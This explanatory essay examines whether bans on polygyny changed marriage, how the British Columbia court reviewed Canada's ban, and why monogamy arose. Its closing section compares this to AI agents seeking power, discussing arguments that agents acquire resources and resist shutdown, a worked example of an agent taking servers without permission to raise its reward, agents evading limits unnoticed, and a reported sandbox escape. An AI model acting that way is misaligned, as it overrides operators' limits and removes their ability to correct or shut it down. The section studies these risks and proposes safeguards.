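Henrich and colleagues also list 1955 as the date of the ban for India as a whole, although the law left Muslims free to practise polygyny. In 2010, Henrich told the court in British Columbia that some Hindu men, including a famous actor, had converted to Islam to avoid the ban and marry again.

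### Did the bans change how people married?

In *African polygamy*, Fenske (2012) tested whether national laws and policies affect polygyny in Africa. The study used surveys from 34 countries between 1986 and 2009, which asked married women whether their husbands had other wives. The answers could therefore include marriages that no government had registered.

Fenske compared women living within 100 kilometres of a border with women on the other side. People near a border often have similar land, climate and customs. If one country's policies reduce polygyny and its neighbour's do not, the rate of polygyny should change suddenly at the border.

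Only seven of the 39 borders had a statistically significant jump. Fenske dismissed four because there were too few survey sites near the border or because the result depended on a few unusual places. The other three jumps were large, but Fenske found no obvious explanation for them. The study used a lenient 10 per cent significance level, so about four of the 39 borders would be expected to show a jump by chance alone.

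The Ivory Coast banned polygyny in 1964, but it remains widespread there. The table converts Fenske's estimates so that a negative number means less polygyny on the Ivorian side of a border than on the other side.

| Neighbour | Difference in percentage points | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberia | −13 | −25 to −1 |
| Guinea | −10 | −90 to +71 |
| Burkina Faso | −9 | −37 to +19 |
| Ghana | +5 | −10 to +20 |
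| Mali | +24 | −5 to +54 |

If the ban had greatly reduced polygyny, most of these differences should be clearly negative, but only the one with Liberia is. However, several ranges are so wide that we can learn almost nothing from them, and even the estimate for Ghana is consistent with a reduction of up to 10 points.

The test also measures the combined effect of every difference between two countries. A ban could have reduced polygyny while another policy increased it, and two neighbours with equally effective bans would show no difference. The results are therefore good evidence that national policies as a whole have rarely made a large difference, but weaker evidence that any particular ban failed.

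Polygyny has declined in much of Africa. In Benin, more than 60 per cent of surveyed women who married in 1970 were in polygynous marriages, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who married in 2000. Some of the younger women's husbands may have taken another wife after the survey, but Fenske found a decline in almost every country after adjusting for age.

Falling child mortality seems to be one reason monogamous marriage spread. A man who wants a large family has less need for a second wife if more of his first wife's children survive. In Nigeria, the share of children who died before age five fell from more than 28 per cent in the early 1960s to about 14 per cent. Fenske estimates that this decline could account for a fall in polygyny of 4 to 10 percentage points.

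Polygyny is also less common today near the sites of Catholic missions from the 1920s. The missions may have changed attitudes to marriage in ways that later laws did not. But missionaries also ran schools and did not choose their locations at random, so the pattern could have other causes.

### What enforcement requires

A ban affects behaviour only if men expect to lose something by breaking it. In Fenske's economic model, a ban acts as a fine on extra wives, which reduces rich men's demand for them and lowers bride prices. Suppose the penalty is worth ten cattle but the authorities catch only one offender in 20. The expected penalty is then half a cow, which would hardly deter a man willing to pay 30 cattle for a bride.

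The law also has to cover marriages that the state doesn't recognise. A man can register his first marriage and hold only a customary or religious ceremony for the second. Canada's law therefore applies to any conjugal union with more than one person at a time, whether or not it is a legal marriage, and carries up to five years in prison. British Columbia's attempts to prosecute the leaders of two polygynous Mormon factions still failed, according to Religion Clause's *Trial Court Upholds Most of Canada's Anti-Polygamy Law* (2011). In Utah, the US government used financial and military pressure as well as criminal law.

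Enforcing a ban on polygyny can harm the wives it is supposed to protect. After the Second World War, France admitted polygynous families from West and North Africa because it needed workers. By the 1990s, more than 200,000 people in France lived in such families, often in cramped homes. Some African women's groups campaigned for the government to discourage the practice.

In 1993 France limited each immigrant to a visa for one spouse and applied the rule to polygynous families already in the country. The Supreme Court of British Columbia recounts that these families had to divorce and move into separate homes or face deportation, and that most could not afford to separate. A government that wants to end existing polygynous marriages, rather than prevent new ones, also has to consider where the other wives will live and who will support them.

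### The British Columbia case

After its prosecutions failed, British Columbia asked its Supreme Court, which is a trial court, whether the polygamy ban was constitutional. The case arose from Bountiful, a community of fundamentalist Mormons in the province. The provincial and federal governments defended the ban, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue against it. Chief Justice Bauman received more than 90 affidavits and expert reports, and about 22 witnesses testified in person.

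The province accepted that the ban would be unconstitutional if polygamy did no harm. Henrich, its principal expert witness, spent four months reviewing the research. He presented an early version of the argument he and his colleagues published in 2012, including the imaginary society of 20 men. He concluded in his report that a "non-trivial increase" in polygyny would create a pool of unmarried men and raise crime.

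The lawyer opposing the ban objected that Henrich had not previously published on polygamy and had started with instructions to investigate its harms. The judge, Bauman, rejected both criticisms. The lawyer also questioned whether correlations could prove that polygyny caused harm, but Bauman replied that causation "need not be proved to a level of scientific proof". The government only had to show a reasoned apprehension of harm, meaning a well-founded reason to expect it.

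This standard may be sensible for a court deciding whether Parliament could pass a law, but it means the ruling is not independent evidence that Henrich's theory is correct. Some of the ruling's scientific details are also wrong or misleading. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found the study of former reform-school boys especially compelling because it tracked them to age 70, although the researchers followed only 52 of the men that long. The court also swapped the figures for two Indian states, making the one with more women appear to have fewer.

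#### Would polygyny spread?

Henrich's prediction depended on polygyny becoming more common if Canada lifted the ban. He thought this plausible, partly because polygynous families might immigrate and because they tend to have many children. He also polled female students in a class, asking them to imagine being in love with two men, an unmarried man of ordinary means and a married billionaire. About 70 per cent said there was at least a 75 per cent chance that they would become the billionaire's second wife. Answers to a hypothetical question don't reveal much about what the students would do, especially since they were told to assume that they loved both men equally.

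Todd Shackelford, an evolutionary psychologist who testified for the other side, agreed that polygyny could spread in North America but called this "terribly, terribly unlikely". Bauman found Henrich more persuasive and cited France as a country where polygyny had taken hold despite a modern economy.

France is a weak example for the argument about unmarried men. The 200,000 people in polygynous families made up less than half a per cent of its population. Many of the wives had come from abroad with their husbands, so their marriages did not reduce the number of women available to men in France. Bauman reasoned that polygyny could become common in particular communities, since the French families had settled close together. This argument is more plausible, especially for communities whose members rarely marry outsiders.

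#### The evidence from Bountiful

Statisticians tried to identify births in Bountiful from family names and places of residence. The Supreme Court of British Columbia compared these with births elsewhere between 1986 and 2009:

| | Bountiful | Local area, including Bountiful | British Columbia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Births to teenage mothers | 10.2% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Average age gap between parents | 8.1 years | 4.2 years | 4.6 years |
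| Mothers born outside Canada | 44.8% | 10.6% | 29.3% |

The method was imperfect, and the judge treated the figures as confirming a trend rather than proving it. Marriage records gave more direct evidence of harm. They showed that girls had moved between Bountiful and related communities in the United States to marry, including two from Bountiful who married at 12 and one at 13.

Births to teenage mothers in Bountiful fell from 28 per cent of all births in 2000 to none in 2008 and 2009, while the average age gap between parents never fell below 7.8 years. Large age gaps therefore do not inevitably lead to teenage births, although greater attention from the authorities may have contributed to the fall.

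The evidence that the community drove out young men was mixed. Among pupils who started eighth grade at its schools, 51 per cent of boys but 76 per cent of girls were still enrolled in the province two years later. Some of those no longer enrolled may have moved to the United States. One man who had left Bountiful said he had never heard of boys being driven out, and that the boys who left did so because they disliked the strict rules.

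#### How the court used the claim about unmarried men

Bauman concluded that polygamy creates a class of mostly poor, unmarried men who are statistically prone to violence, and that polygamous communities force young men out. He treated the surplus of men as a mathematical certainty and expected polygamy's harms to occur wherever people practise it. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, which opposed the ban, had dismissed such "marketplace" harms as specious in its written argument (BCCLA 2011).

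Gaddy, Sear and Fortunato later showed that polygyny need not create a surplus of unmarried men, because population growth and large age gaps between spouses can supply extra brides. Canada has slower population growth and smaller age gaps than most polygynous countries, so polygyny there would be more likely to leave men single. But few men would be left single unless polygyny became common. If men and women were equal in number and one husband in a hundred took a second wife, about 1 per cent of men would be left without a wife.

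Bauman also found that women in polygamous marriages face more domestic violence and depression, and that their children are more likely to die young and do worse at school. He held that the ban restricts religious freedom but that the harms of polygamy justify the restriction. However, he ruled that the government could not use the ban to prosecute people aged 12 to 17 who had married into polygamy.

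## Did monogamy spread because it kept the peace, or because it protected inheritance?

Churches, colonial governments and modernising states spread monogamy around the world, but that doesn't explain why any society wanted the rule in the first place. The two main theories are that it kept the peace among men and that it kept family property together. The theories predict monogamy in different kinds of society, so comparing many societies can help decide between them.

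### What each theory predicts

The peace-keeping theory relies on cultural group selection. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* gives three conditions for this process: groups have to differ in some custom, they have to pass it on, and it has to affect which groups succeed. Marriage rules clearly meet the first two. To meet the third, monogamy has to make a society stronger, and Henrich and colleagues think it does so by reducing crime and conflict and increasing saving and investment. If they are right, monogamous societies should be less violent and more cooperative than similar polygynous ones, at least among the large, complex societies where they expect these benefits.

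In the inheritance theory, land is a rival resource, so each heir's share shrinks as the number of heirs grows. Suppose a man owns 12 hectares and a son needs four to support a family. If the man has one wife and three sons, he can provide for all three. If he has three wives and nine sons, each son gets about 1.3 hectares, too little to support a family. But if there is unclaimed land nearby, the sons can clear their own fields. The theory therefore predicts that monogamy will be most common where farmland is scarce, privately owned and passed from parents to children, but it makes no prediction about violence.

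A man who wants to protect his estate has to limit his legitimate heirs, but not the number of women he sleeps with. Solon's laws on concubines' children therefore fit the inheritance theory well. They fit the peace-keeping theory only if poorer citizens would not have married the concubines anyway.

Monogamy prevents disputes between half-brothers with different mothers, but a man with several wives could also keep his land together by leaving it all to one son.

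### Fidelity and inheritance

Fortunato and Archetti modeled the inheritance theory mathematically in *Evolution of monogamous marriage by maximization of inclusive fitness* (2010). They argued that explanations based on cooperation within groups conflict with the historical and ethnographic evidence, and instead showed how monogamy could benefit individuals.

In the model, as Anderson and Bidner describe it, each man seeks one or more wives and leaves his property either to his wife's children or to his sister's. Women differ in how faithful they are, and so in how sure a husband can be that their children are his.

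A man's genetic relatedness to his own child is 1/2, and to a full sister's child it is 1/4. If the probability that he fathered his wife's child is *p*, his expected relatedness to that child is *p*/2. If *p* is 0.9, this is 0.45, so he does better by leaving his property to his wife's children. If *p* is 0.4, it is 0.2, and his sister's children are the better choice.

In the model, monogamy is stable when men leave property to their wives' children only if their wives are faithful, and women are faithful only if their husbands are monogamous. A man in such a population who sought several wives would father a smaller share of their children. That loss outweighs the advantage of having more wives only if a father's contribution makes a large difference to his children.

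All the men in the model are identical, so the model can't explain why a man far richer than his neighbours would accept the same limit. It also assumes that people find partners at random, which means a rich man can't attract a second wife by offering her more.

The model also doesn't explain why monogamy became law. If a landowner is better off with one wife, he doesn't need a law to stop him from marrying again. The law may have protected the wife's family. Anderson and Bidner point out that a husband's promises about sharing the household's resources may not be credible without a binding contract. A father who gives his daughter a large dowry might insist on a rule that bars any later wife's sons from sharing the estate.

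### A test in nearly 200 societies

Šaffa, Jaeggi, Zrzavý and Duda compared the two theories in *Competition for heritable wealth, not cultural group selection, drives the evolution of monogamy* (2026). According to the University of South Bohemia, their sample of nearly 200 societies ranged from hunter-gatherers to ancient civilisations and historical states.

The researchers used explicit causal models, stating in advance which factors might affect others. From such a model, researchers can work out what to hold constant and which controls would hide part of the effect they want to measure. For example, if dense population leads to both private land and monogamy, they should compare societies with similar population densities.

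The researchers also had to allow for shared ancestry. If one people with private land and monogamy split into ten societies that kept both, counting them as ten independent cases would make one coincidence look like strong evidence. A family tree of human populations lets researchers give less weight to similarities that societies may have inherited from a common ancestor. Minocher, Duda and Jaeggi had already used such a tree to study marriage in *Explaining marriage patterns in a globally representative sample* (2019).

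The results strongly supported the inheritance theory. Monogamy was closely associated with private ownership of farmland and with ecological conditions that make land scarce. The evidence that monogamy spread because it kept the peace was weak and inconsistent, and monogamy did not reliably reduce violence or increase cooperation in complex societies.

In the University of South Bohemia's *Monogamy arose due to inheritance, not due to social stability*, lead author Duda says that both theories draw mainly on European history, although monogamy also emerged repeatedly outside the Indo-European world. Because it covers these separate origins, the study is more informative than a history of Greece, Rome and the Church, which follows a single tradition.

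The weak link with violence is all the more surprising because violence can also cause polygyny. *Causes of Polygyny*, which analysed 142 societies, found that warfare was among the best predictors of it. One possible reason, according to the University of South Bohemia's account of the 2026 study, is that a woman in a dangerous place may prefer sharing a strong, wealthy husband to having a weak one to herself. Even a clear correlation would therefore have supported the peace-keeping theory only modestly, and the researchers didn't consistently find one.

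### Monks, nuns and family land

A second study supports the inheritance theory, though less directly. Parents who worry about dividing their land might send some children to monasteries as well as limit the number of wives. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, tested this idea in 352 societies and found that lifelong religious celibacy occurred mainly in monogamous societies with heritable wealth. Their estimates imply that the odds of having celibate monks or nuns were about five times as high in monogamous societies as in polygynous ones.

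The evidence on land itself was less certain. There was an 89 per cent probability that celibacy was more likely where families passed on land, but the 90 per cent range included no effect. Religion also complicates the comparison, because Christianity and Buddhism were especially likely to have celibate institutions, and Christianity requires monogamy for its own reasons. As in any study of this kind, the estimates also depend on the researchers' assumptions about what causes what.

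### What the test can't settle

The peace-keeping theory is meant to apply to very complex societies, but any worldwide sample of traditional societies contains few of them. Weak evidence for an effect may therefore mean that the effect is small or absent, or that there were too few cases to measure it precisely. Ethnographers also recorded murder rates less consistently than marriage customs, so a test of the link with violence relies on poorer data than a test of the link with land ownership.

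The sample may also leave out the societies that matter most for group selection, which are the ones that collapsed. If polygyny destroyed most of the large states that allowed it, and only those with unusually strong governments survived, a comparison of the survivors could find that monogamous and polygynous states were equally peaceful, even though monogamy had helped many states last. This scenario is speculative, but it shows why a theory about which societies survive is difficult to test using only the survivors.

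The 2026 study is even less informative about how monogamy spread in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. A family tree tracks customs inherited from ancestors, whereas Japan and Turkey copied European law. Dow and Eff (2013), in *When One Wife Is Enough*, note that the spread of monogamy through conquest and migration is well documented, and they accounted for this in their statistical models of 186 pre-industrial societies. But a pre-industrial sample can't show why modern governments banned polygamy.

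Gaddy and colleagues cite the test in their April 2026 reply to Deng as evidence against the theory that polygyny gives way to monogamy because it destabilises societies. Fortunato co-wrote the reply and had helped develop the inheritance theory, so this isn't a fully independent endorsement. The group's own census research is a separate reason to doubt the destabilisation theory. If polygyny seldom leaves large numbers of men without wives, a society has less to gain from banning it.

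The test is therefore good evidence about the conditions in which monogamy arose, and some evidence against monogamy having a large, general effect on violence. It is much weaker evidence on whether monogamy gave a few large states an advantage.

### Why greater inequality can mean less polygyny

The inheritance theory explains why a landowner might want only one wife. Ross and colleagues ask why so few farmers could have had more than one, using data from 29 populations.

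In their model, a man has rival wealth, such as land, and non-rival wealth, such as farming knowledge, which he can pass on in full to every child. Each marriage costs him some of his rival wealth, and he divides the rest among his wives. His reproductive success is

w = n^δ × g^γ × ((m − cn) ÷ n)^μ

where *n* is his number of wives, *g* his non-rival wealth, *m* his rival wealth and *c* the cost of each marriage. The exponents γ and μ measure how much each kind of wealth matters. The exponent δ measures how much he gains from more wives when the wealth available to each wife stays the same. If δ is 1, doubling the number of wives doubles his success. If it is 0.5, his success rises by only 41 per cent, perhaps because he has less time for each family.

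A man has the most children when his number of wives is (m ÷ c) × (1 − μ ÷ δ), where m is his wealth and c is the cost of a wife. In one of the paper's examples, a poor man has one unit of wealth, a wife costs one unit, μ is 0.4 and δ is 0.5. A man with 35 units then has the most children with seven wives. If 5 per cent of men are this rich, and there are equal numbers of men and women, 35 per cent of women have co-wives.

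The paper contrasts this with a more equal population in which 45 per cent of men are rich, with five units each, and reports that 45 per cent of women have co-wives. That can't be right, because 45 women shared among 45 men is one wife each, as the formula also gives, so no woman would have a co-wife. But the point holds if each rich man has ten units, as the table shows for 100 men and 100 women.

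| | Few very rich men | Many fairly rich men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rich men | 5 | 45 |
| Wealth of each rich man | 35 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 60 | 44 |
| Wives per rich man | 7 | 2 |
| Women with co-wives | 35 | 90 |
| Men left single if every woman marries | 30 | 45 |

Wealth is more unequal in the first population, but far fewer women share a husband. Ross and colleagues argue that something similar happened when people moved from gardening on plentiful land to farming on scarce land. A large class of poor peasants emerged, which increased inequality but reduced the share of men who could support two wives.

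Their data support the claim about diminishing returns. They estimate that δ was reliably below 1 in all but four populations. But the number of rich men does less to explain some differences between populations. Among both Himba herders in Namibia and farmers in Bangladesh, the richest 9 per cent of men owned half the wealth, and the Gini coefficients were 65 and 69. Yet they estimate that 98 per cent of Himba wives, but only 29 per cent of Bangladeshi wives, would at some point be married to a man who married more than once. Something other than the concentration of wealth must account for this difference, such as marriage customs or the kind of property people owned.

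The estimates of μ fit poorly with the inheritance theory. They averaged only 0.08 and were particularly low for farming populations. At that average, halving the rival wealth available to each wife would reduce a man's reproductive success by only about 5 per cent. If dividing land did so little harm, it's hard to see why it would lead a society to adopt monogamy. However, the study counted a man's children but didn't measure how those children fared. A landowner with nine poor sons may have few grandchildren, or he may care more about his family's rank than its size.

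In almost all the populations, men who married more often still had more children. Rich men therefore had a reproductive reason to marry again, and a ban on polygyny would have restrained them.

### Why would rulers give up their wives?

Neither model explains why powerful men would make a law against their own interests. Anderson and Bidner describe a model by the economist Lagerlöf (2010) in which they do so because they fear a revolt.

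Suppose a society has 100 men and 100 women, and ten nobles have four wives each. Sixty women are left for the 90 commoners, so 30 commoners stay single and have a reason to overthrow the nobles. If one noble gives up three wives, 27 commoners are still single, and he is hardly any safer. If all ten nobles do the same, every commoner can marry. The nobles therefore need a rule that binds them all.

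The nobles could give the commoners land or money instead, but that might help the commoners pay for a rebellion. In Lagerlöf's model, how willing the elite are to accept monogamy also depends on whether they expect the rule to survive a successful rebellion. Anderson and Bidner suggest that the Church could have helped the rule survive, because a new ruler would find it difficult to change the country's religion.

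This version of the peace-keeping argument doesn't need competition between societies, because the elite adopt monogamy to protect themselves from their own subjects. The argument therefore avoids a difficulty with group selection, which is that powerful men may block a rule that benefits society as a whole. Poor men might promise to compensate the nobles for accepting a ban on polygyny, but they could break that promise once the balance of power had shifted.

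The historical evidence for Lagerlöf's explanation is mixed. Solon's reforms came during a conflict between Athenian aristocrats and poorer citizens, which fits reasonably well. But medieval kings and nobles resisted the Church's marriage rules for centuries, which we would not expect if they had wanted monogamy to protect themselves. The weak results of the 2026 test also count somewhat against the explanation, because it requires monogamy to reduce at least one kind of violence, although a general measure of violence might miss an effect on revolts.

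Other writers suggest that the poor gained the power to demand monogamy when industry made their labour more valuable, or that the Church imposed it to weaken the nobility. Anderson and Bidner ask why workers with more bargaining power would have wanted access to wives rather than higher wages, and why a Church powerful enough to control marriage needed marriage rules to increase its influence. Industry also developed much too late to explain monogamy in Greece and Rome.

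### Voters, older men and educated wives

De la Croix and Mariani (2015) model how marriage law changes when the public can influence it. Rich and poor men and women have different interests in marriage, and which rule prevails depends partly on the size of each group. A poor man may support a ban that improves his chance of marrying, while a poor woman may oppose it if she would rather be a rich man's second wife. As the economy changes the size of these groups, support for monogamy or divorce can also change. The model is more useful for modern politics than for ancient or medieval law, since women had no vote in Athens and neither men nor women voted on the rules of the medieval Church.

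Besides wanting more wives, people may oppose a ban on polygyny because it could reduce the bridewealth they receive for female relatives. Anderson and Bidner report that when Tertilt simulated a ban in sub-Saharan Africa, older men lost the most, partly for this reason. This could help explain why polygyny survives where older men have most of the political power.

Polygyny can also decline without a ban. Gould and colleagues argue that it did so in rich countries because men began to want fewer but better-educated children. This increased demand for women who are good at raising such children, so a man who could afford two wives with little education may prefer one with more. Inequality among women therefore reduces polygyny, unlike inequality among men, which usually increases it.

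This would explain why billionaires seldom seem to want several wives at once, but it is no reason to expect men to compete less. They may compete just as hard for the most desirable wife, as in Zhang's model. They would probably do so more through education and earnings than through violence, but because of economic development rather than monogamy.

Lagerlöf has also proposed a longer-term model in which rich landowners have the spare resources to develop new technology, which eventually makes people's incomes depend less on land. Wealth then becomes more equal and polygyny declines. This almost reverses the inheritance theory, in which monogamy arises because land is scarce and valuable. The 2026 test supports the inheritance theory for traditional societies, but Lagerlöf's model could still help explain why polygyny declined as countries industrialised.

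Laws may also follow changes in what people want. Alger points out that people are less likely to contest a law that matches their existing preferences. If most men already have one wife and want only one, a ban on polygyny may make a common practice law without changing many marriages.

### Could disease have favoured monogamy?

In *Disease dynamics and costly punishment can foster socially imposed monogamy* (2016), Bauch and McElreath propose a different reason for people to enforce monogamy. Bacterial infections such as gonorrhoea and chlamydia can make people infertile. In their computer simulation, based on the demography of hunter-gatherers and farmers, these infections do more damage as groups grow larger.

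Some people in the simulation have one partner and punish those who have several. Punishing others puts them at a disadvantage, so they need some benefit that outweighs it to become common. In large groups, the lower rate of infection can be that benefit. Bauch and McElreath left out other possible benefits of monogamy, such as lower crime, to see whether disease alone would be enough.

The simulation shows that disease could have favoured monogamy, but not that it did. Bacteria spread through sex whether or not the partners are married, so a marriage rule would have given little protection in Greece and Rome, where married men could have sex with women they enslaved. Three wives who are faithful to one husband may also face less risk than one wife whose husband visits prostitutes. And cross-cultural research links high levels of infectious disease in general to more polygyny. Malaria and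 gonorrhoea could affect marriage in different ways, so this finding need not contradict the simulation, but it means disease doesn't clearly favour either system.

### Which explanations require monogamy to calm men?

Most of these explanations could be partly right, because they concern different stages in the history of monogamy. Bauch and McElreath, for example, suggest that individual benefits may have started it and that disease and competition between groups then strengthened it. But only two of the explanations depend on monogamy calming men.

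| Explanation | What it might explain | Does monogamy have to calm men? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural group selection | Why other societies copied monogamous ones or lost to them | Yes, if peace is the advantage |
| Inheritance | Why landowning families favoured one legal wife | No |
| Few rich men and diminishing returns | Why most farmers had one wife | No |
| Fear of revolt | Why an elite gave up its own wives | Yes, enough to prevent revolts |
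| Coalitions of voters | Why a modern country passed a ban | No |
| Demand for educated wives | Why polygyny declined in rich countries | No |
| Sexually transmitted infection | Why people punished those with several partners | No |

Cultural group selection is least convincing as an account of how monogamy began. Fortunato's *Reconstructing the History of Marriage Strategies in Indo-European–Speaking Societies* compared marriage customs across related languages and found evidence that speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of Greek and Latin, were already monogamous. They lived thousands of years before Athens or Rome became powerful, in much simpler societies than those where Henrich and colleagues expect monogamy to help. The reconstruction is indirect and doesn't show that these people had a law against polygyny. But if it is right, Greece and Rome may have inherited the custom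 from people who adopted it for other reasons.

Competition between societies more plausibly explains monogamy's later spread. But the European countries that spread it also had modern weapons, factories and schools. If those explain the countries' success, monogamy would have spread even if it contributed nothing. Likewise, the spread of Islam by conquest doesn't prove that polygyny makes a society stronger.

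To show that monogamy itself helped, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar states and find that those enforcing monogamy became more peaceful and then did better against the others. No study in this debate has done that. On present evidence, inheritance better explains where monogamy arose, while conquest and the copying of European institutions account for much of its modern spread. The peace-keeping theory could still be true of some large states, but it has little direct support.

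Monogamy might still have calmed men as a side effect. If landowners stopped taking second wives to protect their estates, those women could marry other men. In a model by Francesconi and colleagues, which Anderson and Bidner discuss, unmarried men under polygyny spend time pursuing other men's wives, and husbands spend time guarding against them. Monogamy reduces both wasted efforts in the model, and it would do so even if people had adopted it to protect property or avoid disease.

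But families that kept their land together could also leave some sons unable to marry. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace cite research on medieval and early modern Europe, where restricted inheritance pushed growing numbers of sons down the social scale and into the army or the clergy. A farmer with only one wife left other women free to marry other men, but if he left his land to the eldest of three sons, the younger two might still have been too poor to marry. Whether monogamy calmed men in such a society would have depended partly on what younger sons could do without land, since joining a monastery had very different consequences from joining an army.

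## What could this case teach about AI agents that seek power?

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, often using software, money or other computers. Researchers worry that such agents might seek power by acquiring resources, influence or freedom from constraint beyond what a task requires. Men compete for wealth and rank partly because these help them marry, and normative monogamy may reduce that competition by reducing what they gain from high rank. A rule that made power less useful to AI agents might also restrain them, if they seek it for similar reasons. Writers on AI do not appear to have made this comparison, so it is an inference from two separate fields.

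### Two reasons to seek power

A man may raid his neighbours' cattle because he enjoys fighting and winning, or because he has worked out that he needs four more cattle to marry. Natural selection could have produced the enjoyment, as in Alger's model, where competitive men can leave more sons like themselves. Many raiders probably have both motives, but a marriage rule affects the two motives differently. If a man no longer needs more cattle to marry, he loses that reason to raid at once, while a taste for fighting could last for generations.

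AI agents could likewise seek power because they calculate that it is useful, or because training has given them a drive to seek it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential early argument for the first possibility in 2008 and restated it in *rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). He argues that most goals require physical and computing resources, and more resources usually allow better results, so agents with very different goals will all try to get them. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and likens them to those of humans and animals, but in this argument an agent seeks resources because it reasons that they will help it achieve its goals.

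Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they study ideal agents that always choose the best action for their goal. Suppose that every state an agent could end up in has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down can only stay shut down, so its expected reward is 0.5. An agent that can choose between two states can expect 0.67, because it picks the better one, and an agent with nine to choose from can expect 0.9. If an agent could stay forever in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, then shutdown would be the best choice only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that in many environments where people can shut an agent down, the agent does best for most possible goals by staying on and keeping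 its options open.

Some researchers suspect that such worries come from treating machines too much like people. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that humans want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that intelligence alone does not produce this desire. Turner and colleagues reply that their result does not assume human instincts, only that some actions leave more options open than others. LeCun and Zador's objection is a good reason not to expect AI agents to share our evolved drives, but it does not rule out that they would seek power as a means to other goals.

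The theorem concerns ideal agents, and Turner and colleagues left trained agents for later work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) found similar tendencies in a range of decision-making methods, including some that learn from their environment.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may find power useful and still not pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent might also seek some power without seeking enough to threaten humanity, just as most people who want a salary don't want to rule the world.

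Thorstad also questions whether what is true of most possible goals is true of the goals that real agents are likely to have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could also blackmail or murder her, but the fact that there are more crimes he could commit does not make him more likely to have become a criminal. Training does not choose an AI agent's goals at random either.

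The counting also depends on how we describe shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless ones, called Dreamland, where an agent does things like count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that, for most goals, going there is better than carrying on as before. That would make dangerous agents easy to neutralise. But if a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland as another kind of shutdown, we can't infer much about what it will do from the number of states.

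Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer.

Training could also lead an agent to seek power for its own sake. Alexander Turner, lead author on the 2019 paper, makes this argument in a post under the name TurnTrout. People will train agents to complete tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining some power, such as money or access to computers. Training repeatedly reinforces the behaviour that gained it. Turner thinks there is a "decent chance" that the agent ends up seeking power for itself and not just for its user.

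Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned something like this. Researchers trained it to open chests with keys, and when they put it in an environment with many keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would make such a crude mistake, since they learn from text on almost every subject. He reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected the strategy when he suggested it. But a model's answer to a question about a game is weak evidence of how it would play.

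The writer Gwern replied to Turner that a drive of this kind is no different from ordinary calculation. An agent that handles many kinds of tasks should keep some money or computing time in reserve, as people buy insurance, even if it cannot tell what it will need them for. A drive and a calculation may well produce the same behaviour most of the time. But their behaviour should differ if the operator, meaning the person or company running the agent, guarantees it all the computing time its tasks require and makes any extra worthless. An agent that sought computing time only to finish its tasks should then stop seeking more, while one that training had taught to seek it regardless might continue.

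### Capping what the winner gains

The possible lesson from monogamy is that a rule that caps what winners gain may reduce harmful competition without changing what competitors want. The evidence that monogamy has done this is mixed, so the case can suggest measures for AI agents but can't show that those measures would work.

The closest equivalent to limiting each man to one wife would be to limit each agent's computing time, money or access. Designers could also make rewards level off, so that an agent gains nothing extra by doing ten times what its operator asked. Operators could give every agent the resources its task requires, so that it does not have to compete with other agents for them.

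A limit on wives can also help poorer men to marry, but a limit on AI agents' resources would not automatically help the less successful agents. If an operator restricts the most successful agent to ten servers, the others benefit only if somebody gives them the servers it would have used.

A made-up example shows why the measures might need to work together. An agent earns 100 points for finishing a task, and has a 95 per cent chance of finishing it on its own servers. If it takes over more servers without permission, that chance rises to 99 per cent, and it could do ten times as much work, which would earn 1,000 points if rewards had no cap. The operator has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the takeover and cancelling the whole reward.

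| | Expected points on its own servers | Expected points if it takes more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap on rewards | 95 | 891 |
| Rewards capped at 100 | 95 | 89 |
| Rewards capped at 100, but its own servers give it only a 5 per cent chance of finishing | 5 | 89 |

With the cap, an agent that already has enough servers does better by leaving the others alone. The cap does not deter an agent that has too few, just as bridewealth can give a poor man a reason to raid even under monogamy. If the operator never noticed, and so never applied the penalty, taking the servers would raise the capped reward from 95 to 99 points, and an agent that cared only about its reward would still take them.

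The example assumes that agents try to maximise their reward, but training does not necessarily produce such agents. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, rewards make some behaviours more likely in future, and the finished agent may not pursue rewards at all. Designers who make rewards level off during training may therefore weaken the drive for power itself. A marriage law could do that to men only over many generations, if at all. A limit on servers after training is more like a marriage law, because it changes what an agent can gain but not its goals.

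### Where AI is the easier case, and where it is harder

Designers can try to change what AI agents pursue, which is their biggest advantage over the lawmakers who imposed monogamy and had to work with men's existing desires. A company can retrain a model that seeks too much power. If Thorstad is right about how much training matters, retraining could be more useful than any cap. But a company could strengthen the drive for power by accident while trying to make its agents more reliable, if Turner's argument is right.

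Enforcement should also be easier than with marriage, at least while people can understand and control what agents do. The authorities may never hear about a man's second wedding, whereas an operator can give an agent access to only the files it needs, record its actions and turn it off. But a company may not want to restrict a trading agent that earns more as it gains power, much as medieval kings had little reason to apply the Church's marriage rules to themselves.

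Powerful men often got around monogamy, but even a king depended on other people. A very capable AI agent might depend less on others and get around a limit without its overseers noticing. Turner and colleagues' reasoning suggests that it could also have a motive to stop people from shutting it down. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Caps are therefore likely to work best on agents that are not capable enough to be very dangerous.

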